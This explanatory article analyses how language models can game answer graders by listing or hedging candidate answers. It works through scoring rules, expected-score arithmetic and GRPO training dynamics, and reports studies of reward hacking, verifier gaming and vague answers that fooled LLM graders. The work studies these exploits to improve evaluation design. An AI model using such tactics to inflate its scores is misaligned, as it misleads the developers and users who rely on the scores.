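# Hedging and listing candidate answers to satisfy graders that hold a reference answer

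## What counts as hedging or listing answers to satisfy a grader?

Language models are programs that write text in reply to text. Researchers usually test their knowledge with a benchmark, a fixed set of questions that each have a stored correct answer. This is called the reference answer (many papers say "gold answer" or "gold target"). A grader, which may be a few lines of code or another language model, compares each response with the reference answer and grades it. *Measuring short-form factuality in large language models* (Wei, Nguyen and colleagues, 2024) introduced SimpleQA, a widely used benchmark of 4,326 short factual questions, each meant to have a single indisputable answer.

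If a grader only checks whether the reference answer appears somewhere in the response, a model that is unsure between two answers can give both and get full marks. A lenient grader may also accept an answer vague enough to include the correct one. Developers use these grades to train models as well as test them, so models can learn to list answers or answer vaguely.

For example, a model might be asked "In what year was Citibank founded?", where the reference answer is "1812". If the model gives 1812 a probability of 0.4, 1811 a probability of 0.3 and 1813 a probability of 0.2, with the last 0.1 spread over other years, it might answer "1812", "1812 or 1811", or "the early nineteenth century". The score for each answer depends on the grading rule.

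### The grading rules

Graders that compare text first normalize both the response and the reference answer. *BOS Summary* (2026) describes the usual steps for scoring QuAC, a question-answering benchmark: converting everything to lowercase, stripping punctuation and the articles "a", "an" and "the", and collapsing extra spaces. Exact match then gives 1 if the two strings are identical and 0 if they are not. If the reference answer is "1812", a response of "1812." scores 1 because the period is stripped, but "In 1812" scores 0 because "in" remains.

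That penalizes models that answer in sentences, so many researchers prefer containment match, which gives credit if the reference answer appears anywhere in the response. *R1-Searcher* (Song, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) calls it cover exact match. A simple substring search would find the reference "12" inside "1812", so some versions are stricter. *A Negative Result on Cross-Model Activation Transfer in a Pythia Multi-Hop Setting* (2026) requires the reference to appear as a complete word or phrase, and treats the older substring rule as too permissive to support its main claim.

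Token F1 is a compromise between the two. It goes back at least to *SQuAD* (2016), a reading-comprehension benchmark that reported it beside exact match. The rule counts the words that response and reference share. Precision P is the shared words as a fraction of the response, recall R is the shared words as a fraction of the reference, and the score is their harmonic mean:

$$F_1 = \frac{2PR}{P+R} = \frac{2 \times \text{shared words}}{\text{words in response} + \text{words in reference}}$$

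"1812 or 1811" counts as three words, because the tidying removes articles but not "or". One of the three matches the reference, so precision is 1/3, recall is 1 and F1 is 0.5. Writing "1812, 1811" instead raises F1 to 0.67, though the answer is no better.

Containment scoring doesn't measure precision. *Evaluation of retrieval-based QA on QUEST-LOFT* (2025) makes this point for questions with several correct answers, where a containment-style score reduces to a form of recall. The response must include everything on the reference list, and it isn't penalized for anything else it includes. The same logic applies when there is only one reference answer.

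Graders that count matching words can also misjudge answers. Wan, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking the Design of Reinforcement Learning-Based Deep Research Agents*, found that "June 16, 1909" earned an F1 of 0.67 against the reference "June 16, 1911", while "56,000" earned 0 against "56000". Such errors make language-model graders appealing. A language-model grader reads the question, the reference answer and the response, then follows written instructions to return a verdict. The verdict may be yes or no, or a number between 0 and 1. Wei and colleagues use three grades: correct, incorrect and not attempted, the last for responses that neither supply the reference answer nor contradict it.

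With a grader of this kind, the instructions determine how a hedged answer is graded, and they differ on lists. Under Wei and colleagues' instructions, "1812 or 1811" is incorrect, because a hedged contradiction still counts as a contradiction. *SimpleQA Verified* (Haas, Yona and colleagues, 2025) revised those instructions and added a commitment rule, under which the grader judges a response on the single answer it finally settles on and grades it as not attempted if it settles on none. Both sets of instructions class a vague answer such as "around 100k" as not attempted when the reference is "120k", and "the early nineteenth century" seems to be the same kind of answer.

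| Grading rule | "1812" | "1812 or 1811" | "the early nineteenth century" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact match | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Containment match | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Token F1 | 1 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Model grader, instructions of Wei and colleagues | correct | incorrect | not attempted |
| Model grader, instructions of Haas and colleagues | correct | not attempted | not attempted |

The last two rows give the grade that the instructions call for. A real language model may return something else.

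### From grade to reward

In reinforcement learning, the model being trained, called the policy, attempts a question, and a grader scores the attempt. That score becomes the reward. Wan and colleagues train agents that search the web before answering. These agents receive a reward only at the end, and it depends only on the answer.

Training can turn a grading rule into a model's habit even if the model has no plan to satisfy the grader. In one method that Wan and colleagues use, the policy makes eight attempts at each question, and the algorithm subtracts the group's average reward from the reward of each. An update then makes the above-average attempts more likely and the below-average ones less likely. Suppose the eight attempts at the Citibank question are "1812" three times, "1811" twice, "1813" once, some other year once, and "1812 or 1811" once. Under containment match, four of the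 eight earn 1 and the average is 0.5, so the list's adjusted reward is +0.5, the same as for the correct answer, "1812", alone. Under exact match, the list's adjusted reward is −0.375, and under token F1 it is only about +0.06.

Reward hacking is the general term for raising the measured reward without doing the task the reward was meant to measure. *Countdown-Code* (2026), which studies number puzzles with a checking program that the model can tamper with, counts an attempt as a hack if the proxy reward (the one the grader gives) is 1 and the true reward is 0. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) treats a model grader's score as the sum of true quality, the grader's biases and noise, and calls it hacking when training increases the bias term. The first definition applies to a single response, whereas the second describes a change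 over the course of training.

A behavior related to answer-listing is naming individual cases instead of stating a rule. In *LLMs Gaming Verifiers*, Helff, Delfosse and colleagues (2026) gave models logic puzzles that require a general rule, such as "a train is eastbound if it carries a red car". GPT-5-mini sometimes listed the eastbound trains by name instead. The checker accepted these lists because it tested only whether the right trains came out as eastbound. Helff and colleagues detected the lists by renaming the trains, since a real rule still works after the change and a list of names does not. Unlike "1812 or 1811", these lists contained only correct items, but both kinds of response can pass the check without giving the answer the task required.

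### Four forms

The simplest form is the candidate list, where the response names two or more rival answers without showing a preference. Examples are "1812 or 1811" and "1811, 1812 or 1813". The three years in the second list cover nine-tenths of the imagined model's probability. Whether such a list raises the expected score depends on the grading rule and on how the model's probability is spread across answers.

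A response can also give the right answer and add a hedged rival, as in "1812, though possibly 1811". Containment match gives this full credit and token F1 gives it 0.4. It is correct under the commitment rule, because it settles on 1812, but incorrect under the original SimpleQA instructions. One of the worked examples in those instructions is about a football match in which Wout Weghorst scored. A response that names him and adds an unsure guess that Virgil van Dijk also scored counts as incorrect. Only someone who has the reference answer can recognise this form. The model is giving its best guess and a runner-up, and containment match would also have given it full credit if the reference had been "1811".

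The catch-all answer names no candidate and is so vague that the reference answer falls within it. *GLM-4.5V and GLM-4.1V-Thinking* (2025), a report on a family of image-and-text models, describes pilot experiments in which, after more than 500 training iterations, the policy answered a counting problem with "a correct number between 0 and 10" and a relativity question with "a velocity very close to the speed of light". Some language-model graders gave these answers high rewards. A string-matching rule would normally give them little or nothing, so this is mostly a problem for graders that assess meaning. The word "correct" in the counting answer adds no information about the count, but it may have raised the reward simply by asserting that the answer was right.

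If a reference answer is true, so is any catch-all answer or candidate list that covers it. Citibank was founded in 1812, so it is also true that it was founded in "1812 or 1811" or in "the early nineteenth century". A grader based on logical implication can therefore give such answers high scores. *How Correct Is Your Answer?* (Yotkova, Kastreva and colleagues, 2026) proposes a metric that turns the reference and the response into full statements and uses a classifier to estimate whether each implies the other. The metric gives a weight of 0.85 to the direction from reference to response and 0.15 to the reverse direction, where a statement that neither follows nor conflicts still earns 0.30. With a perfect classifier, both Citibank answers would score 0.85 + 0.15 × 0.30, or about 0.9 out of 1. This score is calculated from the formula, not taken from an experiment. The paper distinguishes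 eight classes of answer but has none for "A or B".

The last kind of response contradicts itself or the reference while still mentioning the reference. Tran (2026), in *Not One Belief*, points out that containment match credits "Norman Rockwell, not Edward Hopper" when the reference is Edward Hopper. On the Citibank question, "1811, not 1812" denies the right answer but gets full credit under containment and 0.5 under token F1, the same scores as "1812 or 1811". Khatore, Sridharan and colleagues (2026), in *Gaming the Answer Matcher*, tested a deliberate version, with the correct answer near the start and a conflicting one later. They had to show the model the answer choices to produce it. A model that already knows the answer has little reason to write this way, so the form probably turns up more often by accident. *MemLens* (2026), a benchmark of long-term memory, warns that substring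 matching inflates scores when a model's visible reasoning happens to mention the reference before reaching a different answer.

### What does not count

Abstaining differs from hedging because "I don't know" names no candidate and earns nothing under any of the string rules. Some authors, however, use "hedged" for abstaining. Haas and colleagues list Claude Opus 4 as having "hedged" on 64.5% of questions, but that column counts every question the model did not attempt, including refusals.

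Honest doubt about a single answer is different too. "Probably 1812, but check it" is a hedge in the ordinary sense, but it commits to one year. The SimpleQA instructions accept such answers if the year is right.

An answer that adds harmless detail to a single candidate isn't hedging either. "1812, when James Madison was president" still gives only one year. Song and colleagues use this pairing of bank and president as a worked example. Yotkova and colleagues build the distinction into their classes, ranking a right answer with accurate additions well above a right answer with a false one. Token F1 reverses that order here, giving the Madison answer 2/7, or 0.29, and "1812 or 1811" 0.5.

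A model can also influence a grader through style. *When the Judge Gets Played* (2026) describes a model that learned in training to use headers, bullet points and bold type, which led a GPT-4o grader to mark its wrong answers correct. The policy in *AdvancedIF* (2025) began adding lines such as "all instructions are followed". Both are reward hacking, but neither works by covering more of the possible answers.

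### Honest or strategic?

The same answer can be an honest report of uncertainty or a hedge to satisfy the grader. A model with the probabilities given above that replies "1812 or 1811, I can't tell which" tells the user fairly how uncertain it is, and many users would prefer that to a confident "1812". A model that was rewarded for listing answers over thousands of training questions could write the same sentence. *Countdown-Code* can compute its true reward exactly because arithmetic is either right or wrong, but the true reward for "1812 or 1811" on the Citibank question depends on what the person asking needed.

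It is therefore safer to describe how a response affects its score, and to call it a strategy only when evidence beyond the wording supports that. Repeated sampling can provide such evidence. Wei and colleagues asked a model the same question 100 times and found that the answers it gave more often were also more often right. If a model says 1812 nearly every time it has to choose one year, but lists three years when it doesn't have to choose, doubt is a poor explanation for the list. Training comparisons give better evidence about causes. Helff and colleagues trained two identical models, changing only the checker. The shortcut spread under the naive checker but stayed near zero under the one that renamed the trains. This shows that the reward produced the habit, but not whether the model represents anything like an aim to fool the checker. In Khatore and colleagues' experiments, the researchers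 supplied the strategy themselves by prompting the models to turn vague and offer several answers whenever they were unsure.

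## When does naming several answers raise the expected score?

A response's expected score is its average score over many questions like the Citibank one, where the model gives its best candidate a probability of 0.4, its second 0.3 and its third 0.2. The calculation assumes that these probabilities are accurate, so that the best candidate is right on four such questions in ten. Real models are less well calibrated. Wei and colleagues found that models consistently overstated their confidence when asked to give it as a percentage.

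The arithmetic of lists is older than the problem with language models. Mortier, Wydmuch and colleagues (2019), in *Efficient Set-Valued Prediction in Multi-Class Classification*, studied classifiers that can return several labels instead of one, such as a shortlist of possible diseases for a doctor to investigate. A set of s labels scores g(s) if the right label is in it and 0 otherwise. For any given length, the best set consists of the s most probable labels, so its expected score is

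$$E(s) = g(s)\,(p_1 + p_2 + \dots + p_s)$$

where p₁ is the probability of the best candidate, p₂ that of the second, and so on. *Compact set-valued deep ensembling in multi-class classification* (2026) still uses scores of this form, with g falling as the set grows.

Under containment match, g is 1 for any number of answers. Naming one, two or three years gives an expected score of 0.4, 0.7 or 0.9, and any further year with a non-zero probability would add a little more. Under exact match, g is 1 for a single answer and 0 for anything longer, so the expected score is still 0.4 for "1812" but 0 for a list.

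A list of s candidates can have a higher expected score than the single best guess only if g(s) is greater than 1/s. This is because no candidate is more probable than the best one, so s candidates together cover at most s times p₁. If g(s) equals 1/s, a list can at most tie with the best guess. If g(s) is below 1/s for every list of two or more, Mortier and colleagues prove that the single best guess always wins. They regard this as a defect because they want an unsure classifier to return a shortlist, so they require g(s) to be at least 1/s. The designer of a benchmark with one right answer per question usually wants a rule that doesn't reward lists.

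### Token F1

Suppose a response names k candidates of equal length that share no words, and one of them is right. Precision is 1/k and recall is 1, so token F1 is 2/(k+1), which is higher than 1/k when k is at least 2. If lists of one, two and three years have a 0.4, 0.7 and 0.9 chance of including the right year, their expected scores are 1 × 0.4 = 0.40, 2/3 × 0.7 = 0.467 and 1/2 × 0.9 = 0.45, so the two-year list is the best response.

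Adding a second candidate raises the expected score when 2/3 × (p₁ + p₂) is greater than p₁, which simplifies to p₂ > p₁/2. Here 0.3 is more than half of 0.4, so adding the second year helps. In general, adding a candidate to a list of k raises the expected score only if its probability exceeds 1/(k+1) of the combined probability of the candidates already listed. The third year would need more than 0.7/3, or 0.233, and it has only 0.2. Mortier and colleagues also prove that under F1, once adding a candidate lowers the expected score, adding more lowers it further.

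Listing several answers can raise expected F1 by less than it can raise the expected score under containment match. The k candidates have a combined probability of at most k times p₁, so a list's expected F1 is at most 2k/(k+1) times p₁, which is always less than 2p₁. It gets close to 2p₁ only when the model's probability is spread almost evenly over many candidates. With ten equally likely candidates, naming one earns 0.10 on average and naming all ten earns 0.18, whereas containment match would give the full list 1.

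These figures assume that the list contains only candidates. The extra word in "1812 or 1811" cuts its score to 0.5 when one of the years is right, so its expected score is 0.35, below the 0.40 for "1812" alone. Joining two single-word candidates with "or" can never raise the expected score above that of the best guess, because the second candidate would have to be more probable than the first. Writing "1812, 1811" avoids the penalty, but if the program strips the slash from "1812/1811" without leaving a space, the answer becomes one eight-digit word that matches nothing.

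| Rule | One year | Two years | Three years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Containment match | 0.40 | 0.70 | 0.90 |
| Token F1, commas only | 0.40 | 0.467 | 0.45 |
| Token F1, with one "or" | 0.40 | 0.35 | 0.36 |
| 1/s | 0.40 | 0.35 | 0.30 |
| Exact match | 0.40 | 0 | 0 |

The word "or" lowers the list's score less as the candidates get longer. If they were two-word names with the same probabilities, the list's expected score would be exactly 0.40, the same as for the best guess alone. With three-word names, it would be 0.42.

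When candidate answers share words, listing a second one can lower the expected score. Suppose the question asks for the full date, the reference is "June 16, 1812", and the model is certain of the day and month but has the same doubts about the year. "June 16, 1812, 1811" scores 0.86 if one of its years is right and 0.57 if neither is, for an expected score of 0.77, compared with 0.467 for two bare years. But a single date with the wrong year still scores 0.67, so the expected score of "June 16, 1812" alone is 0.4 + 0.6 × 0.67 = 0.80. Adding the second year would raise the expected score only if that year's probability were above 0.4.

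Token F1 therefore rewards some lists and penalizes others, sometimes when they differ only by a comma. Developers still use it as a training reward. In *PiCA*, Liu, Niu and colleagues (2026) train a search agent whose final-answer reward combines a format check with an F1 score, and Wan and colleagues cite seven earlier search-agent projects that used F1 as a reward.

### A grader that sometimes accepts lists

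A language-model grader may accept a list on one occasion and reject a similar one on the next. Let a be the probability that it marks a two-year list correct when the list includes the reference answer. Suppose also that it always accepts a correct single answer and never accepts a response that lacks the reference. "1812 or 1811" then has an expected score of 0.7a, and it beats "1812" when

$$a > \frac{p_1}{p_1 + p_2} = \frac{0.4}{0.7} \approx 0.57$$

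A grader can reject two in five lists that contain the correct answer, and listing can still be the better policy. The acceptance rate at which listing breaks even depends on how unsure the model is. It is 50% when the two candidates are equally likely, which is the minimum for a two-item list. It is 89% when the model gives its best candidate a probability of 0.8 and its second 0.1. A model that knows the answer has little to gain from a list even if the grader is lenient.

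The more likely a response is to include the correct answer, the less lenient the grader has to be for it to beat the best guess. A list of all three years has a 0.9 chance of including the correct answer, so it beats the best guess if the grader accepts more than 44% of lists that do. "The early nineteenth century" covers at least those three years, so the same acceptance rate is enough for it.

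Other grader errors shift the threshold somewhat. If the grader accepts only 90% of correct single answers, the threshold drops from 57% to 51%, because committing to one year now earns a lower expected score. If the grader wrongly accepts 5% of all responses that lack the reference answer, the threshold rises to 59%, because single guesses omit that answer more often than lists do and so benefit more from the error.

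A single acceptance rate also hides differences between phrasings. A grader might accept "1812 or 1811" 30% of the time and another phrasing of the same list 70% of the time. Its average acceptance rate could then be below the threshold while one phrasing still raised the expected score, and training would favor that phrasing if the policy ever produced it.

### When a list counts as not attempted

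Under the commitment rule, a list that doesn't commit to one answer is graded "not attempted", the same as "I don't know". Haas and colleagues introduced the rule so that listing several guesses would be "not beneficial". Whether listing raises the expected score still depends on how the benchmark scores "not attempted".

If "not attempted" scores the same 0 as "incorrect", an uncommitted list scores 0 and any guess is better. Epoch AI, a research organization that runs the benchmark of Haas and colleagues, scores it this way. It reports the proportion of questions answered correctly, and it tells models in the prompt to give a single best guess and that a wrong one carries no penalty. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) argue in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* that models state falsehoods partly because training and evaluation reward guessing over acknowledging uncertainty.

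The F-score that Wei and colleagues defined for SimpleQA treats the two grades differently. It is the harmonic mean of two proportions: correct answers out of all questions, and correct answers out of the questions the model attempted. With N questions, A attempts and c correct answers, it comes to

$$F = \frac{2c}{N + A}$$

Now take one question that the model could either answer or leave. If it leaves the question, the score is 2c/(N + A). If it answers with a guess that has probability p of being right, the number of attempts rises by one and the expected number of correct answers rises by p, so the expected score is 2(c + p)/(N + A + 1). Comparing the two gives

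$$\frac{2(c+p)}{N+A+1} > \frac{2c}{N+A} \quad\Longleftrightarrow\quad p > \frac{c}{N+A} = \frac{F}{2}$$

A model gets a higher expected F-score by leaving a question unanswered when the probability that its best guess is right is less than half the F-score it would have without answering that question.

For example, on a test of 100 questions, a model that attempts 80 and gets 50 right has an F-score of 100/180, or 0.556, and a threshold of 0.278. If it also answers ten of the remaining twenty, and those guesses are right 40% of the time, as "1812" would be, it has 54 correct answers from 90 attempts and the score rises to 0.568. If only 20% of the guesses are right, it has 52 correct answers and the score falls to 0.547.

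An uncommitted list would beat "1812" only if half the F-score exceeded 0.4, which requires an F-score above 0.8. A model that attempts 90 of 100 questions and gets 80 right is just above that threshold, at 0.842. If it also guessed on the last ten and got 40% of them right, it would have 84 correct answers out of 100, and its score would fall to 0.840. Even for this model, the list does no better than "I don't know". Under the original SimpleQA instructions, the list would do worse than both "1812" and "I don't know", because it would count as a wrong attempt.

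Lipton, Elkan and Naryanaswamy (2014), in *Thresholding Classifiers to Maximize F1 Score*, proved the corresponding result for classifiers that decide whether a label applies to each item in a batch. If the probabilities are accurate, the F1-maximizing classifier applies the label wherever the probability is at least half the best achievable F1. Since F1 can't exceed 1, the threshold can't exceed 0.5, which is consistent with Wei and colleagues' observation that a guess with a better than even chance always helps. When the best achievable F1 is low, much less likely guesses also raise the score.

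Lipton and colleagues stress that the right decision about one item depends, oddly, on all the others. An item with a probability of 0.1 should get the label if it is the most probable in its batch, but not if many others in the batch are at 0.5. Similarly, a guess with a 40% chance of being right is worth making on a hard benchmark but may not be on an easy one.

The threshold was about 28% for Gemini 2.5 Pro (F-score 55.6) and about 14% for Claude Opus 4 (F-score 28.3), based on the scores Haas and colleagues reported in 2025. If Claude Opus 4 had guessed on every question it skipped and been right one time in five, its score would have risen to about 32. *Thomson* (2026) describes abstention under this metric as "neither free nor fatal" and still uses the metric in its report on a family of models.

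The F-score also makes a fallible grader easier to exploit. Suppose the grader usually follows the commitment rule but sometimes marks a covering list correct. A rejected list counts as not attempted and doesn't lower the score, whereas a wrong guess does. For the model with 50 correct answers from 80 attempts, "1812 or 1811" has a higher expected score than "1812" once the grader accepts about 24% of covering lists, compared with 57% when a rejected list and a wrong guess are scored the same.

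Wei and colleagues also describe a score with a fixed penalty, in which a correct answer earns 1, an unattempted question 0 and a wrong answer −w. Guessing then raises the expected score only if p is greater than w/(1 + w), regardless of how the model does on the other questions. The threshold is 50% with w = 1 and 90% with w = 9. The penalty discourages the guess "1812", which has an expected score of −0.2 when w = 1, but it doesn't stop a grader that accepts lists from rewarding them. Under containment match with the same penalty, listing two years would have an expected score of 0.4 and listing three would have 0.8, so the penalty would widen the gap between a list and a single guess.

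### How training amplifies an edge

Group-relative policy optimization (GRPO), a reinforcement-learning method that *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced, starts from the same adjusted reward as the earlier training example: a response's reward minus its group's average. It then divides by the standard deviation, which measures how widely the group's rewards are spread. The result is called the advantage:

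$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r)}{\text{std}(r)}$$

Suppose that seven of eight sampled responses each name one wrong year, and the eighth lists several years, including the right one. Under containment match, the list scores 1 and the others score 0. The mean is 0.125 and the standard deviation is √(0.125 × 0.875), or 0.331, so the list's advantage is 0.875/0.331, about 2.65 standard deviations. Each other response has an advantage of −0.38. *Klear-Reasoner* (2025) uses this formula, which divides by the full group size to compute the standard deviation. Code that divides by one less than the group size gives the list an advantage of 2.47.

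*Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (Mroueh, 2025) gives the general expression for rewards of 0 or 1. If a fraction p of the group succeeds, each success has an advantage of √((1 − p)/p). The advantage is 1 when half the group succeeds and √7 (about 2.6) when one in eight does. In a group of 64, the size *DeepSeekMath* used, a lone success would have an advantage of 7.9.

On the Citibank question, a list will rarely be the only response in its group marked correct, because seven single guesses that are each right 40% of the time all miss in only about 3% of groups. If the policy names the right answer one time in twenty, seven single guesses all miss about 70% of the time, but a short list will often miss too. The largest advantages therefore go to lists that happen to succeed on hard questions.

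Dividing by the standard deviation can also cancel the discount that token F1 applies to lists. If the list scores 0.5 and the other seven responses score 0, the mean and the standard deviation are both half what they would be if the list scored 1, so its advantage is still 2.65. The discount matters only when the same group contains a better response.

This can favor lists even when they earn less on average. For example, suppose a model gives seven single answers and one list for each of three questions. On the first question, only the list earns anything, and it earns 0.5. On the other two, the list earns 0 and four of the seven single answers earn 1. The lists average 0.17 and the single answers 0.38, yet the lists' advantages are +2.65, −1 and −1, which add up to +0.65. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes the underlying bias, which is that advantages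 are larger on questions where nearly all answers are right or nearly all are wrong.

Other algorithms would amplify the edge less sharply. *SPPO* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) replaces the group with a trained estimate of how likely the policy is to succeed on the question, and subtracts that estimate from the reward without dividing the result. With an estimate of 0.125, a successful list would get +0.875. Both methods favor the successful list, and both give every word of the response the same credit, including the "or".

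The effect compounds because a more likely response turns up in more groups. If each update raised the odds of a list by 5%, lists would go from 1% to half of all responses in about 94 updates. Real training isn't so regular. GRPO limits the credit a response can gain from a single large change in its probability, and it usually penalizes drift from the starting model, so an advantage of 2.65 doesn't translate directly into a change in behavior.

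The argument also assumes that the policy learns a general habit of listing answers that carries over from one question to another. On a single question, training doesn't favor a list containing the correct answer over the correct answer alone. In Mroueh's idealized analysis, each round of training multiplies the probability of every rewarded response to a question by the same factor, so "1812" gains proportionally as much as "1812 or 1811". Listing has an advantage only because the same format succeeds on more questions than any single guess does. If the policy instead learns that Citibank was founded in 1812, it is no longer uncertain about the year, and listing no longer helps.

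Finally, GRPO can reinforce listing only if the policy sometimes produces lists. If the policy never samples a list, no list can receive an advantage, even if the grader would have accepted it. Mroueh proves that GRPO raises the probability of earning the reward above that of the starting model, but the proof requires the starting probability to be above zero. If 1% of responses are lists, about 8% of groups of eight will contain at least one, as will about 47% of groups of 64.

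## What do grader instructions say about hedged and multiple answers?

Examiners and quiz organizers had to decide how to mark lists of candidate answers long before language models existed, and grader prompts mostly use the same few rules.

### Exams, quizzes and TREC

The closest precedent is TREC, a series of text-retrieval conferences run by the US standards agency NIST, because the answers judged there also came from programs. In its early question-answering contests, systems returned short strings of text drawn from a collection of documents, and a string could easily contain several names, one of them right. NIST's *TREC-9 Track Evaluation*, a set of slides about the contest held in 2000, lists "no distracting information" among the criteria for judging answers, which it describes as unchanged from the year before. The slides don't define "distracting", though adding a second year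 to the answer 1812 would seem to qualify. One assessor judged all the answers to a question, about 309 on average, and so in practice decided alone what was distracting.

AQA's *GCSE Biology 8461/1F Paper 1 Foundation Tier Mark scheme* (2023), for an exam that pupils in England take at about sixteen, gives rules for marking students who write more answers than the question asked for. The general principle is "right + wrong = wrong", and each error cancels a correct response. On a one-mark question about the pH of an acidic solution, "green, 5" and "red, 8" both score 0, but "red, 5" earns the mark because AQA treats "red" as neutral. On a two-mark question asking for two magnetic materials, "iron, steel, tin" earns one mark. By this rule, "1812, 1811" would score 0, while "1812, when James Madison was president" would keep its mark.

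Other examiners decide case by case. In Cambridge International's *Science mark scheme terms for teachers*, NOT labels a wrong answer that cancels a right one given beside it, and IGNORE labels a wrong answer that the examiner can disregard. Someone who knows the subject has therefore decided before marking starts how to treat the extra answers students are likely to give, whereas a general-purpose grader prompt has to cover thousands of questions with one rule.

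If a question asks for three ticks and a candidate makes more, examiners for WJEC, a Welsh exam board, count the correct ones and deduct a mark for each extra tick, down to a minimum of zero. Suppose a student is sure of two statements and can't choose between two others, one of which is right. Ticking the first two and one of the others earns 2.5 marks on average, while ticking all four earns 3 − 1 = 2. An extra tick gains at most the one mark it loses, so it never raises the total. WJEC is more lenient when candidates misread the paper and answer both of two alternative questions. Examiners then mark both and award the higher mark, much as containment match treats a list.

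Quiz organizers usually judge a single answer. Under NAQT's *Official Rules* for Buzzword, a quiz competition, the judge counts only the first answer and anything after it that makes it more specific. The judge therefore treats "Nixon, Watergate" as Nixon and "Nixon, Fred" as Fred Nixon. The U.S. Department of Energy also trains moderators of its National Science Bowl to take the first answer. Questions Unlimited has a harsher rule that rejects the whole answer if a player volunteers more than the question needs and gets part of it wrong.

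A first-answer rule removes the benefit of listing without penalizing it. "1812 or 1811" counts as 1812 and "1811 or 1812" as 1811, so listing gives the model in the Citibank example no better than the 0.4 chance it has with a single guess. But the rule would be awkward for language models, which often work toward an answer as they write. A response that considers 1811, rejects it and settles on 1812 would fail.

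### The original SimpleQA prompt

Wei and colleagues published their grader prompt in 2024, and later authors have copied much of it. The prompt explains the three grades mainly through examples, most of them about the names of Barack Obama's daughters, Malia and Sasha.

The prompt permits hedging and guessing as long as the response includes everything important in the reference answer and nothing incorrect or contradictory. One of the correct examples gives both names and adds that the speaker isn't sure and would have to double-check. A wrong answer is still incorrect when hedged, as in a response that suggests a child named James and then recommends checking up-to-date sources.

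Two of the examples of incorrect answers contain both correct names. One is "Malia, Sasha, and Susan". The other offers Malia and Sasha, or Malia and Jackie, or Joey and Malia, without choosing. By the second example, "1812 or 1811" is also incorrect.

The two examples are logically different. The answer "Malia, Sasha, and Susan" falsely claims a third daughter, while an answer that lists three possible pairs is true, because one of the pairs is right. The explanation beneath the examples, that a factual statement in the answer contradicts the reference, fits the added daughter much better than the list of alternatives. Without the second example, a grader could reasonably have accepted "1812 or 1811".

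The football question about Wout Weghorst comes from the paper's table of definitions, which also classes the plain list "Virgil van Dijk and Wout Weghorst" as incorrect. But the table isn't part of the prompt, so the grader isn't given the football examples.

Neither set of examples includes a response that names two rivals and then picks one, such as "1811 or 1812, most likely 1812". The ban on incorrect information counts against such a response, as does the football example, in which the answer adds van Dijk as an unsure second scorer. In its favor, the response never asserts 1811, and the prompt explicitly allows hedging. "Incorrect" seems the more likely grade, but the wording doesn't require it.

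The prompt counts a vague answer as not attempted if it lacks the important information but doesn't contradict it. When the question asks for the names of Obama's children, saying that he has two is not attempted, while saying that he has three is incorrect. By the same reasoning, "between 1800 and 1820" would be not attempted if the correct year is in that range and incorrect if it isn't. The grade for an incomplete answer also depends on whether the response admits the gap. "Malia." alone is incorrect, but a response that gives Malia and admits to being unsure of the other name is not attempted.

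The examples for numbers contain a possible loophole. If the reference is "120k", "100k" is graded incorrect but "around 100k" is graded not attempted, so a wrong answer with "around" isn't penalized. The prompt has no example in which "around" precedes the right number. If a grader treats that case like other hedged right answers, "around 1812" would be graded correct if the reference is 1812 and not attempted if it is a nearby year.

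Hedging would raise the F-score slightly. The model with 50 correct answers from 80 attempts on 100 questions has an F-score of 0.5556. Answering one more question with "1812" raises its expected score to 0.5569. Answering "around 1812" would raise it to 0.5587 if every miss counted as not attempted.

### SealQA and internal consistency

*SEALQA* (Pham, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) introduced a benchmark of questions for which a web search returns conflicting or unhelpful results. Its grading prompt, adapted from Wei and colleagues, keeps their sentence on hedging and their examples about the Obama children, so "1812 or 1811" would still be graded incorrect.

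They added one rule: "Do not give credit for an answer if it contains any internal inconsistency." In their example, the question is how many NBA players have scored at least 60 points in a single regular-season game since 2024, and the reference answer is 8. A response is incorrect if it gives the total as 8 but lists seven or nine players, or if it starts with 8 and later concludes 7 or 9.

The original SimpleQA prompt did not include this rule. It barred contradictions only as a condition on hedging and otherwise compared the answer with the reference. *FreshLLMs* (2023), which tested models on questions about current events and other facts, including some with false premises, had a similar rule. The primary or final answer had to be accurate when it stood alone, and any additional information could not contradict it or change how a reader would understand it. Tu Vu worked on both *FreshLLMs*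 and the paper by Pham and colleagues, who call their protocol "relaxed", the name of the more lenient of the two modes in *FreshLLMs*. The resemblance suggests that they carried the idea over, though the wording is different.

*FreshLLMs* was stricter about doubt than either later prompt. It credited a response only if it gave a "confident and definitive answer" or if the correct answer was obvious from the response. "1812 or 1811" clearly fails this test. "Probably 1812, not sure" might also fail, although Wei and colleagues would accept it.

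The consistency rule also affects models that correct themselves. Suppose a response begins "Citibank was founded in 1811", then rechecks the evidence and correctly concludes that the year was 1812. The NBA example covers only a change from right to wrong, but the rule applies to any inconsistency, so this response should get no credit either. That is a harsh penalty on a benchmark where the search results conflict and a model may have good reason to change its answer. But the rule also stops a model from stating two answers in different places and getting credit for whichever one matches.

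Pham and colleagues also removed some of the original instructions, including the one about numbers, so their grader's prompt has no "around 100k" example to apply to a response like "between 1800 and 1820". Under the general definition, that response is still "not attempted", because it doesn't give the year and doesn't contradict it.

### The commitment rule

Haas and colleagues began their revision by looking for responses that the original grader graded inconsistently. They collected answers from several models and graded each one ten times at a high temperature, which makes a model's output more random. Then they read the answers whose grades varied most.

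Some of these answers were correct but included extra detail. Asked who governed Assam from February to May 1949, a model correctly named Sri Prakasa but said his term ended in May 1950. Others avoided the question. Asked how many years a character in the television series *Severance* had worked in his department (the reference answer was 7), a model replied that the show gives no exact number but that he had been there for a very long time.

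The revised prompt runs to 1,124 words, up from 963, and changes the treatment of lists in three places:

- In the section on correct answers, the sentence permitting "hedging and guessing" now permits hedging and several candidates, as long as the response "eventually commits to a single candidate answer" and that answer is right.
- In the section on incorrect answers, a hedged statement now fails if it commits to a wrong answer. Previously any incorrect statement failed, hedged or not.
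- The example with three possible pairs of daughters moves from incorrect to not attempted, with an added sentence in which the speaker admits not knowing which pair is right.

The paper's explanation is slightly looser than the prompt. It requires a response to commit to one candidate "as the more likely answer", which "1811 or 1812, most likely 1812" does. That response scores the same as a bare "1812", correct if the year is 1812 and incorrect if it is 1811, so a model neither gains nor loses by mentioning its second choice.

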